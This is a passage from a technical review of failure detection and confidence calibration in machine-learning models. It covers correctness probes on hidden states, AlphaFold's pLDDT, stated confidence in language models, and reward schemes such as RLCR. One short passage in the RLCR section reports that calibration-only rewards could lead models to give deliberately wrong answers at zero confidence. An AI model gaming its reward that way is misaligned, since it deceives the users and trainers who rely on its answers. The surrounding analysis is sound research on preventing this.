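*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods optimised for detecting out-of-distribution inputs did comparatively badly at detecting wrong answers. One reason, according to Postels and colleagues, is that a method can be good at spotting unfamiliar inputs without taking the predictive model into account. If a weak and a strong classifier learned from the same photographs, a new photograph is equally novel for both, but they are not equally likely to get it wrong.

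Researchers also confuse the two in the other direction, by using output confidence to detect novel inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. Li and colleagues found that scores such as the largest softmax probability could hardly separate these familiar photographs from images of new classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6. They also trained the language model BART to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and set a threshold that let through 95% of familiar examples. More than 95% of the examples from another collection, SNLI, got through as well, which is no better than chance. But SNLI has the same kind of question and the same three possible answers. Letting through the examples that the model answers correctly is therefore the right decision, unless the goal is to detect novelty.

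Li and colleagues argue that detecting new classes can conflict with staying accurate on altered images of the old ones. People usually want a model to work on photographs from a different hospital or camera, so designers build networks to ignore such harmless changes. A measure based on the network's predictions should then ignore them too. In the researchers' tests, outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about outliers, improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on altered images of the old classes by more than 10%.

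They extend the criticism to epistemic uncertainty. With unlimited training data, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its weights and its epistemic uncertainty vanishes, but it can still receive unfamiliar inputs. In a small experiment with a last-layer Laplace approximation, detection of these inputs got worse as the training set grew. The argument is sound for a fixed network in which only the last layer is uncertain. It applies less to deep ensembles, whose members' predictions can continue to differ far from the training data.

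The criticism shows that these measures have errors which better formulas can't remove, but a measure that ranks most unfamiliar inputs correctly may still be worth using when it takes almost no compute. Li and colleagues themselves find that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. Detecting misclassified inputs and detecting unfamiliar ones are also not always conflicting goals. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents a method for detecting misclassified images that also improved detection of unfamiliar ones, though by only 0.64 percentage points of AUROC. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for testing a system on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, which is closer to how people use it.

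Another option is to combine two separate scores, as *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does for a model that infers people's intentions from pictures and text. One score estimates the probability *a* that the picture and text don't belong together, and the other estimates the probability *b* that the answer is wrong when they do. The method calibrates each score separately on labelled examples, then calculates the overall risk as *a* + (1 − *a*)*b*. For example, if *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, the overall risk is 0.28.

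This formula counts every mismatched input as a failure, which is how Gao and colleagues define unreliability, but it would overstate the risk of error on unfamiliar inputs, because the model can still get some of them right. If an input has a 90% chance of being unfamiliar, and the model errs on 30% of unfamiliar inputs and 10% of familiar ones, the formula gives a risk of 0.91, while the actual chance of error is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.28. Calculating the actual chance requires the error rate on unfamiliar inputs, which one can measure only with labelled examples of them.

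## Can a small classifier on hidden states predict whether an answer will be right?

A correctness probe is a small classifier trained to distinguish the hidden states that precede right answers from those that precede wrong ones. Its score is a form of output confidence. Distances between hidden states measure how familiar an input is, whereas the probe's score also reflects whether the model got similar inputs right. If the probe uses only hidden states from the question, its score is available before the model generates any tokens.

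### How to train a probe

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tried to predict whether a program would pass its tests before the model wrote it. The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has about 4 billion parameters. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect questions. Di Cicco used 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with automatic tests.
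2. Let the model answer each question once, and grade the answers. Here 40% of the programs passed.
3. Store one hidden state per question, taken at the last token of the prompt. In this model it is a vector h of 2,560 numbers.
4. Fit a logistic regression to 80% of the questions. It learns one weight per number, w, and a constant b, so that P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) matches the grades as well as possible.
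5. Compute the AUROC on the other 20%.

With 2,560 weights and only about 355 training tasks, a plain regression could fit the training grades perfectly and still fail to predict grades on new tasks. Di Cicco therefore compressed the hidden states to fewer dimensions and penalised large weights. Di Cicco also chose the layer and the strength of the penalty using only the training tasks, since choosing them by their test scores would have inflated the result.

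Averaged over 50 random splits, the probe had an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657, so Di Cicco also subtracted from each dimension the part that a linear fit on prompt length could predict. The probe's AUROC fell only to 0.842. The study gives a 95% interval of ±0.008 for the main result, but all 50 splits reuse the same 444 tasks, so the interval is a poor guide to how the probe would do on new tasks. The tasks also ranged from easy to hard, and the study did not control for difficulty.

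Once the model has read the prompt, running the probe adds almost no computation. Most of the effort goes into grading the answers used to train it. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne et al., 2025) reports robust results from a similar probe with as few as 160 graded answers, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540. Training took under three minutes on an ordinary processor. Grading takes little effort when software can run tests or compare short answers, but a lot when a specialist has to read each reply. Probes also need the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to closed models usually don't provide.

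### Transfer between subjects

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on one subject works on others. They used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Their probe is even simpler than logistic regression. It averages the hidden states of the questions that the model got right (μ_right) and of those it got wrong (μ_wrong), and scores a new question by its position along the line between the two averages:

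score = (h − midpoint) · (μ_right − μ_wrong) / ‖μ_right − μ_wrong‖

They trained the probe on TriviaQA, a broad set of trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to other datasets. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on text embeddings, which a separate OpenAI model computes as vectors from the question's wording alone. The table gives the range of AUROC over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe on hidden states | Classifier on question text |
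|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, unseen questions | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Simple sums | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

On new trivia questions, the text classifier usually beat the probe. A version with boosted decision trees did so for all six models, with AUROCs of 0.834 to 0.898. The probe did better only when the subject changed, which suggests that the hidden states contain some information about success that the wording of the question lacks.

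The advantage disappeared on GSM8K, where the probe was close to chance no matter how many trivia questions it was trained on. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained it on GSM8K, it classified 65 to 67% of cases correctly, so the hidden states did contain some information about success on word problems, but along a different direction. The directions learned from the smaller sets were also mostly close to perpendicular to one another, so a probe trained on one narrow subject may mainly pick up cues specific to that subject.

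Some models output "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer, and these questions had the lowest probe scores. One of Mistral 7B's highest-scoring errors gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. The probe seems to measure something like confidence, which can be high even when the answer is wrong.

Even when a probe ranks answers well on a new subject, a given score may no longer correspond to the same chance of being right. On simple sums with Llama 3.3 70B, the trivia probe had an AUROC of 0.835. But when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a threshold chosen on trivia to predict which sums the model would get right, the accuracy was 0.520, barely better than a coin toss. A probe trained on sums reached 0.943. Probabilities fitted to trivia would have the same problem, so getting more than a ranking requires graded answers from the new subject.

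Most studies of probes report only AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration. *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) is an exception. Its probe reads hidden states partway through a maths solution, before and after the model asks a question about its own work. The probe's Brier scores ranged from 0.157 for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.121 for a 14-billion-parameter one. These scores are hard to interpret because the models solved most of the problems. If 90% of the solutions were right, always predicting 0.9 would give a Brier score of 0.09. Using the probe to decide when the model should ask for help didn't improve the results, because the interventions spoiled right solutions about as often as they fixed wrong ones.

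### Is the probe only detecting hard questions?

A probe can have a good AUROC without using any information about the particular answer. Suppose half of the questions are easy and the model gets 90% of them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 50% right. A score that only separates easy questions from hard ones has an AUROC of 0.74. If the model answers the same hard question twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, both answers get the same score.

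A probe's warning that a question is hard can be useful even if the probe bases it only on the question's length. But if the text alone gives the same warning, the hidden states are unnecessary, and the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model has self-knowledge, meaning information about its own success that an outside observer lacks.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes how a probe can get a misleadingly high score by detecting that a question mentions 2025, if the test mixes easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training data end. The remedy is to add questions about obscure older facts that the model gets wrong, and to test the probe on older questions only. The paper also compares every probe with a classifier given only features of the prompt, such as its year, subject, length and keywords.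 Only the probe's margin over that baseline counts as evidence of information internal to the model.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows how much such a baseline can change the conclusion. Kirin tested Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token, on artificial logic puzzles. The probe read the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in solutions that had not yet stated an answer. On a first set of 599 puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of those tokens.

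Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and added six facts about each puzzle to the baseline, including the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline now scored 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain over the baseline ran from −0.006 to 0.109. This baseline is stronger than any available in practice, because one of the six facts was which option is correct. Kirin included it because the hidden states also contained that information. Still, most of the large gain on the first set disappeared in a fair comparison.

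Comparing two answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. In 73 such pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, the probe gave the right answer the higher score 74% of the time (95% interval 64 to 83%), while the baseline did so 52% of the time. So the hidden states contained information about more than the question's difficulty. But a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens scored 75%, so the information was also in the visible text.

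Later checks suggest that the probe may have detected how soon the model stated an answer more than whether the answer was wrong. In most pairs, the model stated the wrong answer sooner, and the probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly. It ranked 52% of the other pairs correctly. On GSM8K, the same comparison gave 53%, with an interval that included chance.

The grades can also create a false result. When Kirin limited solutions to 224 tokens, 61% of the answers to GSM8K problems counted as right. With 448 tokens, 94% of the answers that the grading program could read were right, so many of the "errors" had been unfinished solutions. A probe trained on the first set of grades would have partly learned which solutions run long. Some failures of Di Cicco's programs, which had a limit of 1,024 tokens, may have the same cause.

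*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state probes in the usual setting, where the model writes a reply. It also found that rough automatic labels of correctness created an apparent signal that persisted on new data. In a stricter test, the model judged statements about where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. The false statements used end points from other questions, so the wording alone did not reveal whether a statement was true. On short paths, which the model could partly work out, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On long paths, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54. Hidden states can thus contain information that the output lacks, but mainly when the model has made some progress on the problem.

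### Reading another model's hidden states

A different control replaces the model's hidden states with those of another model. If a probe on Llama's hidden states predicts Qwen's errors as well as a probe on Qwen's own, the information isn't specific to Qwen. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics. In mathematics, probes on another model's hidden states did as well as probes on the model's own. On factual questions, this was true for two of the three models.

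One reason is that different models often fail on the same questions. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a sign that Llama will fail also predicts that Qwen will fail. To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5% in every comparison on factual questions, but still had none in mathematics.

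The factual advantage grew from the early-to-middle layers onwards, which would fit with a model retrieving facts that the other hasn't stored. This advantage is decent evidence of some self-knowledge, but the 5% figure exaggerates its practical value. The two models always have opposite results on the selected questions, so anything an outside probe has learned about the other model's success pushes it towards the wrong prediction. The advantage nearly disappears on an ordinary mixture of questions.

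### Semantic entropy as the training target

Probes can also be trained on labels other than graded answers. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy, the spread of a model's sampled answers over distinct meanings. For each training question, they generated one main answer and stored a hidden state from it, then sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and computed their semantic entropy. They divided the questions into high and low entropy at the threshold that made the values within each group as close together as possible. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state.

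Training on a thousand questions takes about 11,000 generations plus the entailment checks, but no grading, so any collection of questions will work. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer per question. It can also use the hidden state at the question's last token, before the answer begins.

These probes were better than correctness probes at finding wrong answers on new tasks, but not as good as the sampling methods they imitate. Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to read from hidden states because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. Even a probe that predicts entropy accurately will miss a false answer that the model gives every time, because the entropy is low. The probe outputs the probability that entropy is high, and converting this into a probability that the answer is right would require graded answers.

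### Fine-tuning on graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, tested whether it helps to change the model, which a probe leaves as it is. Using Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, they compared a small network on frozen hidden states with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small additional matrices. In the best version, the fine-tuned model was given the question and the proposed answer and asked whether the answer was correct, and the probability of "yes" was used as the confidence.

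A classifier on the frozen hidden states beat untrained methods on multiple-choice questions but not on open-ended ones, where fine-tuning did clearly better. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000. The training needed a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to the original ones. Without it, the ECE was 30% instead of 11%, while the AUROC hardly changed (0.702 against 0.716). Using the method takes one more pass over the question and answer with the added matrices switched on.

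To check what the fine-tuned models had learned, Kapoor and colleagues also replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, so that only the question could predict the grade. The resulting predictor did about as well as the frozen probe and much worse than the normal fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned models had therefore learned something about how answers fit questions, as well as which questions are hard. The frozen probe may have learned little beyond which questions are hard, since classifiers on general-purpose text embeddings also matched it.

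The models could also predict errors in answers that weren't their own. Mistral 7B predicted Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama 2 7B did. Someone with graded answers from a closed model can therefore train an open model to predict the closed model's errors.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) fine-tuned ten open models, together with a linear probe, to predict the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions before they answered. The questions covered general science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories absent from the training set. The confidence that the models stated in words before training had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on each question, while the probe's confidence after training had a correlation of 0.73.

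They then compared this confidence with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Consistency is the degree to which its probabilities are concentrated on one option, correct or not:

consistency = 1 − entropy of the option probabilities ÷ ln(number of options)

Suppose a model gives one of four options 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it is not.

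On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was high on questions the model reliably got right, but also on many it reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, where the test categories closely resembled the training categories, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic predictors on science and medicine, confidence followed consistency instead. Across 38,581 test questions, the more a question differed in meaning from the training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

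Yax and colleagues interpret these as two forms of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own knowledge. In the first-person form, the probe measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, which it can do for any question. This form appeared early in training and transferred between subjects. In the third-person form, the predictor has learned how well the model does on certain kinds of question, as an observer could from a list of its results. This form appeared later and generalized little beyond the training data. A probe on the middle of the network instead of the end could still predict consistency but largely failed to predict accuracy, so the consistency signal isn't simply a copy of the final output.

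A predictor trained to predict accuracy can easily end up measuring consistency instead. Suppose the model is right on 80% of the questions where it gives one option 0.97. A predictor that can't tell the right answers from the errors minimises its squared error by predicting 0.78 for all of these questions. Its average is exactly right, so it is calibrated on them, but it gives the confident errors the same score as the right answers. On a new subject with more confident errors, it still predicts 0.78, which is too high.

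The hidden states may contain no general sign of a confident error, because training texts include falsehoods and a model can store a falsehood the same way it stores a truth. If so, fine-tuning can catch such errors only where graded answers have shown that the model tends to fail, and other errors need an outside check. For multiple-choice questions in an unfamiliar subject, a trained predictor may also add little to the entropy of the option probabilities, which takes one pass and no training. It is more useful for written answers, where measuring consistency otherwise takes many samples. This is a guess, because Yax and colleagues tested small models and did not test written answers.

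### AlphaFold's confidence score

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, includes a widely used predictor of this type (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, 2021). A small network takes the final hidden vector for each amino acid and predicts how accurate AlphaFold's structure is around that point. Its training labels come from comparing AlphaFold's predictions with experimental structures.

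The label is a score from 0 to 100 called lDDT. For each amino acid, it is based on the experimental distances to neighbours within 15 ångströms (1.5 nanometres). The score is the average of the percentages of these distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If those are 60%, 80%, 95% and 100%, the score is about 84. The small network divides the scale into 50 bins, gives each a probability, and outputs the mean, known as pLDDT. A pLDDT of 90 therefore means that the network predicts a local score of 90, not that the structure has a 90% chance of being right.

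Jumper and colleagues compared the two scores on 10,795 protein chains whose experimental structures appeared after the training data were collected. The best straight line was

lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

so chains with an average pLDDT of 90 had an actual score of about 88.6 on average. This is very good calibration. The correlation was 0.76, which still leaves a good deal of scatter among individual chains, and averages over whole chains can't show whether the score is equally reliable for each amino acid.

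*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) applied AlphaFold to nearly all human proteins. About 58% of the amino acids had a confidence score (pLDDT) above 70, and 36% had one above 90. Scores below 50 strongly indicated disorder, meaning the region has no fixed shape on its own. A low score can therefore come from disorder in the protein or from a failure of the model.

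When Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with X-ray data in 2023, most matched closely, but some parts with very high confidence were wrong, including in the relative positions of large sections of a protein. pLDDT is a poor measure of these positional errors because it covers only distances between near neighbours. AlphaFold has a separate score, the predicted aligned error, for how distant parts are placed relative to one another.

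## Is the confidence a model states in words reliable?

A probe needs hidden states and graded answers, but one can also ask a language model how confident it is. A reply such as "Canberra. Confidence: 85%" is only a few tokens longer than the bare answer, and this works even with closed models whose developers reveal no probabilities. Stated confidence also applies to the meaning of an answer rather than its exact wording.

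### Where the number comes from

A model generates a stated confidence, such as "85", like any other token. Suppose that after "Confidence:" the model gives "90" a probability of 0.5, "80" a probability of 0.3 and "60" a probability of 0.2. For the same answer to the same question, always picking the most likely token gives 90, while random sampling gives 60 a fifth of the time. The stated number need not match the probability the model assigns to the answer or the chance that the answer is right.

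A model's stated confidence may only reflect what people tend to write. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, in multiples of 5, and suggested that models imitate the way people talk about confidence.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares two accounts of where the stated number comes from: it is either a readout of the token log-probabilities or the result of a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. According to a summary of this research in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models compute a confidence while they write the answer, store it in hidden states next to the answer, and retrieve it when prompted for a number. The stored states explained some of the variation in stated confidence that log-probabilities did not, which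 favours the second account.

A model's stated confidence can fail to reflect information available in its logits. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* calls this a readout failure. It describes the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, as uninformative, and finds that the entropy of the logits from a single pass separates right answers from wrong ones much better.

### Ways of asking

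Xiong and colleagues compared five prompts:

- **Direct:** give an answer and a confidence.
- **Step by step:** reason first, then give both.
- **Self-probing:** in a new chat, show the model the question and its answer, and ask how likely the answer is to be correct.
- **Multi-step:** give a confidence for each step of the reasoning. The product is the overall confidence, so five steps at 95% give 77%.
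- **Top-K:** give the K best guesses, with a probability for each.

No prompt was best everywhere. Self-probing, which needs a second generation, had the most consistent advantage for GPT-4, and top-K did best for GPT-3.5.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, also varied how many guesses the model made, and compared confidence stated as a number with confidence stated in phrases such as "likely". The table shows the ECE they measured for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on trivia, science exam questions and questions that invite misconceptions.

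| Way of asking | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess with a number | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Two guesses with numbers | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| Four guesses with numbers | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| One guess, number requested afterwards | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Phrase, converted using a survey of people | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrase, converted using graded answers | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

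On the science questions, asking for four guesses instead of one cut the calibration error by almost three quarters but hardly changed how well confidence ranked the answers. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by the accuracy of the most confident answers, averaged over all possible cut-offs, and this average rose only from 0.744 to 0.763. Considering alternatives therefore mostly lowered confidence that had been too high throughout.

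The scale on which a model states its confidence also matters. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026; also known as *Rescaling confidence*) found that on the usual 0–100 scale, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of responses. On a 0–20 scale, confidence separated right from wrong answers better, after allowing for accuracy. Responses still clustered on round numbers even when the scale had irregular end points.

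When a model states the same confidence for many answers, that confidence is less useful for ranking them by how likely they are to be right. In an extreme case from Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 reasoned step by step through school maths problems, got 93.6% right and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its stated confidence could not be used to tell the wrong answers from the right ones.

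### Two findings from 2023

The two 2023 papers seem to reach opposite conclusions. Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than their own probabilities, which post-training tends to distort. GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024 on TriviaQA and 0.350 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.078 and 0.445 for its own probabilities. Xiong and colleagues found persistent overconfidence. Over eight sets of questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.18 and AUROC of 0.627, compared with 0.52 and 0.513 for GPT-3.

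Both findings can be true, since stated confidence can be better calibrated than a poor alternative and still be poorly calibrated. An ECE of 0.350 is poor in absolute terms. The papers also used different questions. Tian and colleagues tested factual knowledge, while Xiong and colleagues included arithmetic, counting and law.

In the first comparison, Tian and colleagues estimated the probability of an answer from ten samples because token probabilities were not available for the closed models. They were really comparing stated confidence with agreement among samples, which takes ten times as many generations. Stated confidence did well for the computation it takes, but the comparison provides little evidence about the probabilities of a single pass.

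In tests by Xiong and colleagues, agreement among several answers was clearly better than stated confidence at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, its stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.564, compared with 0.730 for agreement among five answers. On school maths problems, the scores were 0.548 and 0.927.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Later models often state their confidence more reliably, but they vary a lot. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and some older chat models, following a publicly registered analysis plan. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles but mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions.

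People show the same "hard–easy effect", and it can arise without a general bias towards overconfidence. Suppose stated confidence changes half as much as accuracy, and the two are equal at 75%. Stated confidence is then 85% on a test with 95% accuracy and 60% on a test with 45% accuracy.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables supply the true probability for any guess. With a margin of one year, the models stated a 34.2% chance on average, but the true probability was 9.6%.

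Average ECE over the whole test was 0.037 for models marketed as reasoning models and 0.150 for the others. The reasoning models also used round numbers less often (61% of responses against 91%). But the other models include older and smaller ones, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence grew almost exactly as fast as difficulty, so its stated confidence barely changed with the width of the margin.

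*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but did not improve further at the high one, where it was 0.121.

The test has 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. A quarter are "unknowable", such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.367. Five of the fifteen models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence.

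One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. This near-tie hides a difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so always stating 82.7% would have scored 0.143. The volunteer's reported accuracy was 70.5%, for which the same calculation gives 0.208. The volunteer's confidence thus improved on a constant by much more. (The volunteer's accuracies on the four types of question average 66%, not 70.5%, but the conclusion is the same with either figure.)

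The newest models are not all well calibrated either. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried in other text. Users therefore can't assume that "95% sure" implies the same accuracy from two models of the same year.

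### Radiology

RadLE 2.0 ("Radiology's Last Exam") tests whether models leave a diagnosis to a person when they should. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India developed it and gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Each answer comes with a confidence from 0 to 4. A right answer at high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer at high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

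The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Among the models, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, nearly as high as the radiologists', but not the highest main score. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for that model, 45% for trainees and 83% for radiologists on the first version of the test, which counted only right answers. The lab says several models would have scored much better on version 2.0 if they had withheld more answers, especially open-weight and specialised medical models, which tried nearly every case.

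The RadLE 2.0 score does not quite measure calibration. If gains and losses match at every confidence level, an answer with probability p of being right and s points at stake earns s(2p − 1) points on average. When p is above 0.5, this average grows with s, so a model scores best by stating the highest confidence for every answer that is more likely right than wrong. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 2 points on average with 10 at stake but only 1 with 5 at stake, even though the lower stake better reflects the uncertainty. The score therefore shows how well a model separates answers that are more likely right than wrong from the rest, which is useful for handing over cases, but a high score would not show that the model's confidence levels are accurate.

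Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, compared stated confidence with agreement among 20 repeated answers in GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o. Only the share of repeats that gave a particular answer, multiplied by their average stated confidence, correlated significantly with correctness in all four models. Its AUROC was 0.826 for Gemini 3 Pro, but with only 94 cases the 95% interval ran from 0.731 to 0.920. This measure also takes 20 generations, so it loses the main advantage of asking the model once, which is that it takes little compute.

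### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward ignores stated confidence, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty. In their method, RLCR, the model writes an answer and a confidence q, and receives

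reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p, so for any answer, the model gets the highest average score by stating the probability that the answer is right. At p = 0.7, stating 0.7 scores 0.49 on average, stating 1 scores 0.40 and stating 0.5 scores 0.45. The first term rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 20% chance of being right scores only 0.04 on average, even when the model states 0.2.

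The correctness reward is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 would score 0, while an honest 70% answer would score −0.21 on average. Damani and colleagues note that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could push larger models towards such deliberate errors. A logarithmic penalty has the same problem even with the correctness reward, because the penalty has no upper limit. An honest 60% answer would then score about −0.07 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate error.

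They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the evidence. The table also shows averages over six other sets of questions.

| Confidence measure | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other questions: ECE | Other questions: AUROC |
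|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Stated, after ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Answer-token probability, after ordinary training | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Separate classifier, after ordinary training | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated, after RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR hardly affected accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1%, against 63.0% with ordinary training). Its Brier score was 0.21, and stating 62.1% every time would have scored 0.235, so most of the improvement came from matching the overall level of stated confidence to the accuracy. The ordinarily trained model's token probabilities were slightly better at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones than RLCR's stated confidence was for its own answers.

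Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the ECE on HotpotQA but raised it from 0.40 to 0.46 on the other questions, so Damani and colleagues' claim that it worsens calibration holds only for the latter. The model trained this way has an ECE equal to its error rate on both (37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other questions), as it would if it stated about 100% confidence every time. Its calibration on HotpotQA improved only because its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%.

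RLCR also asks the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty, which raised the average output on HotpotQA from 92 tokens to 249. Without the analysis, the RLCR-trained model averaged 113 tokens and its ECE was still 0.09. Asking the ordinarily trained model for an analysis barely helped (its ECE was 0.34), so the reward mattered much more than the prompt.

On new kinds of question, RLCR's ECE of 0.21 is still high, and the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers sometimes added up to more than 100%. The proof covers what earns the most reward in training, and a model can learn to earn that reward on HotpotQA without learning to judge its answers to other questions. Similarly, Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy on unfamiliar subjects.

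*ConfTuner* (2025) trains a model's stated confidence using the probabilities it gives to all the possible confidence tokens, for example from 0 to 100, instead of only the number it prints. ConRad, a 2026 method described by MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich, uses a logarithmic reward to train the confidence a model states in radiology reports, either for the whole report or for each sentence.

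### Rewarding agreement in meaning

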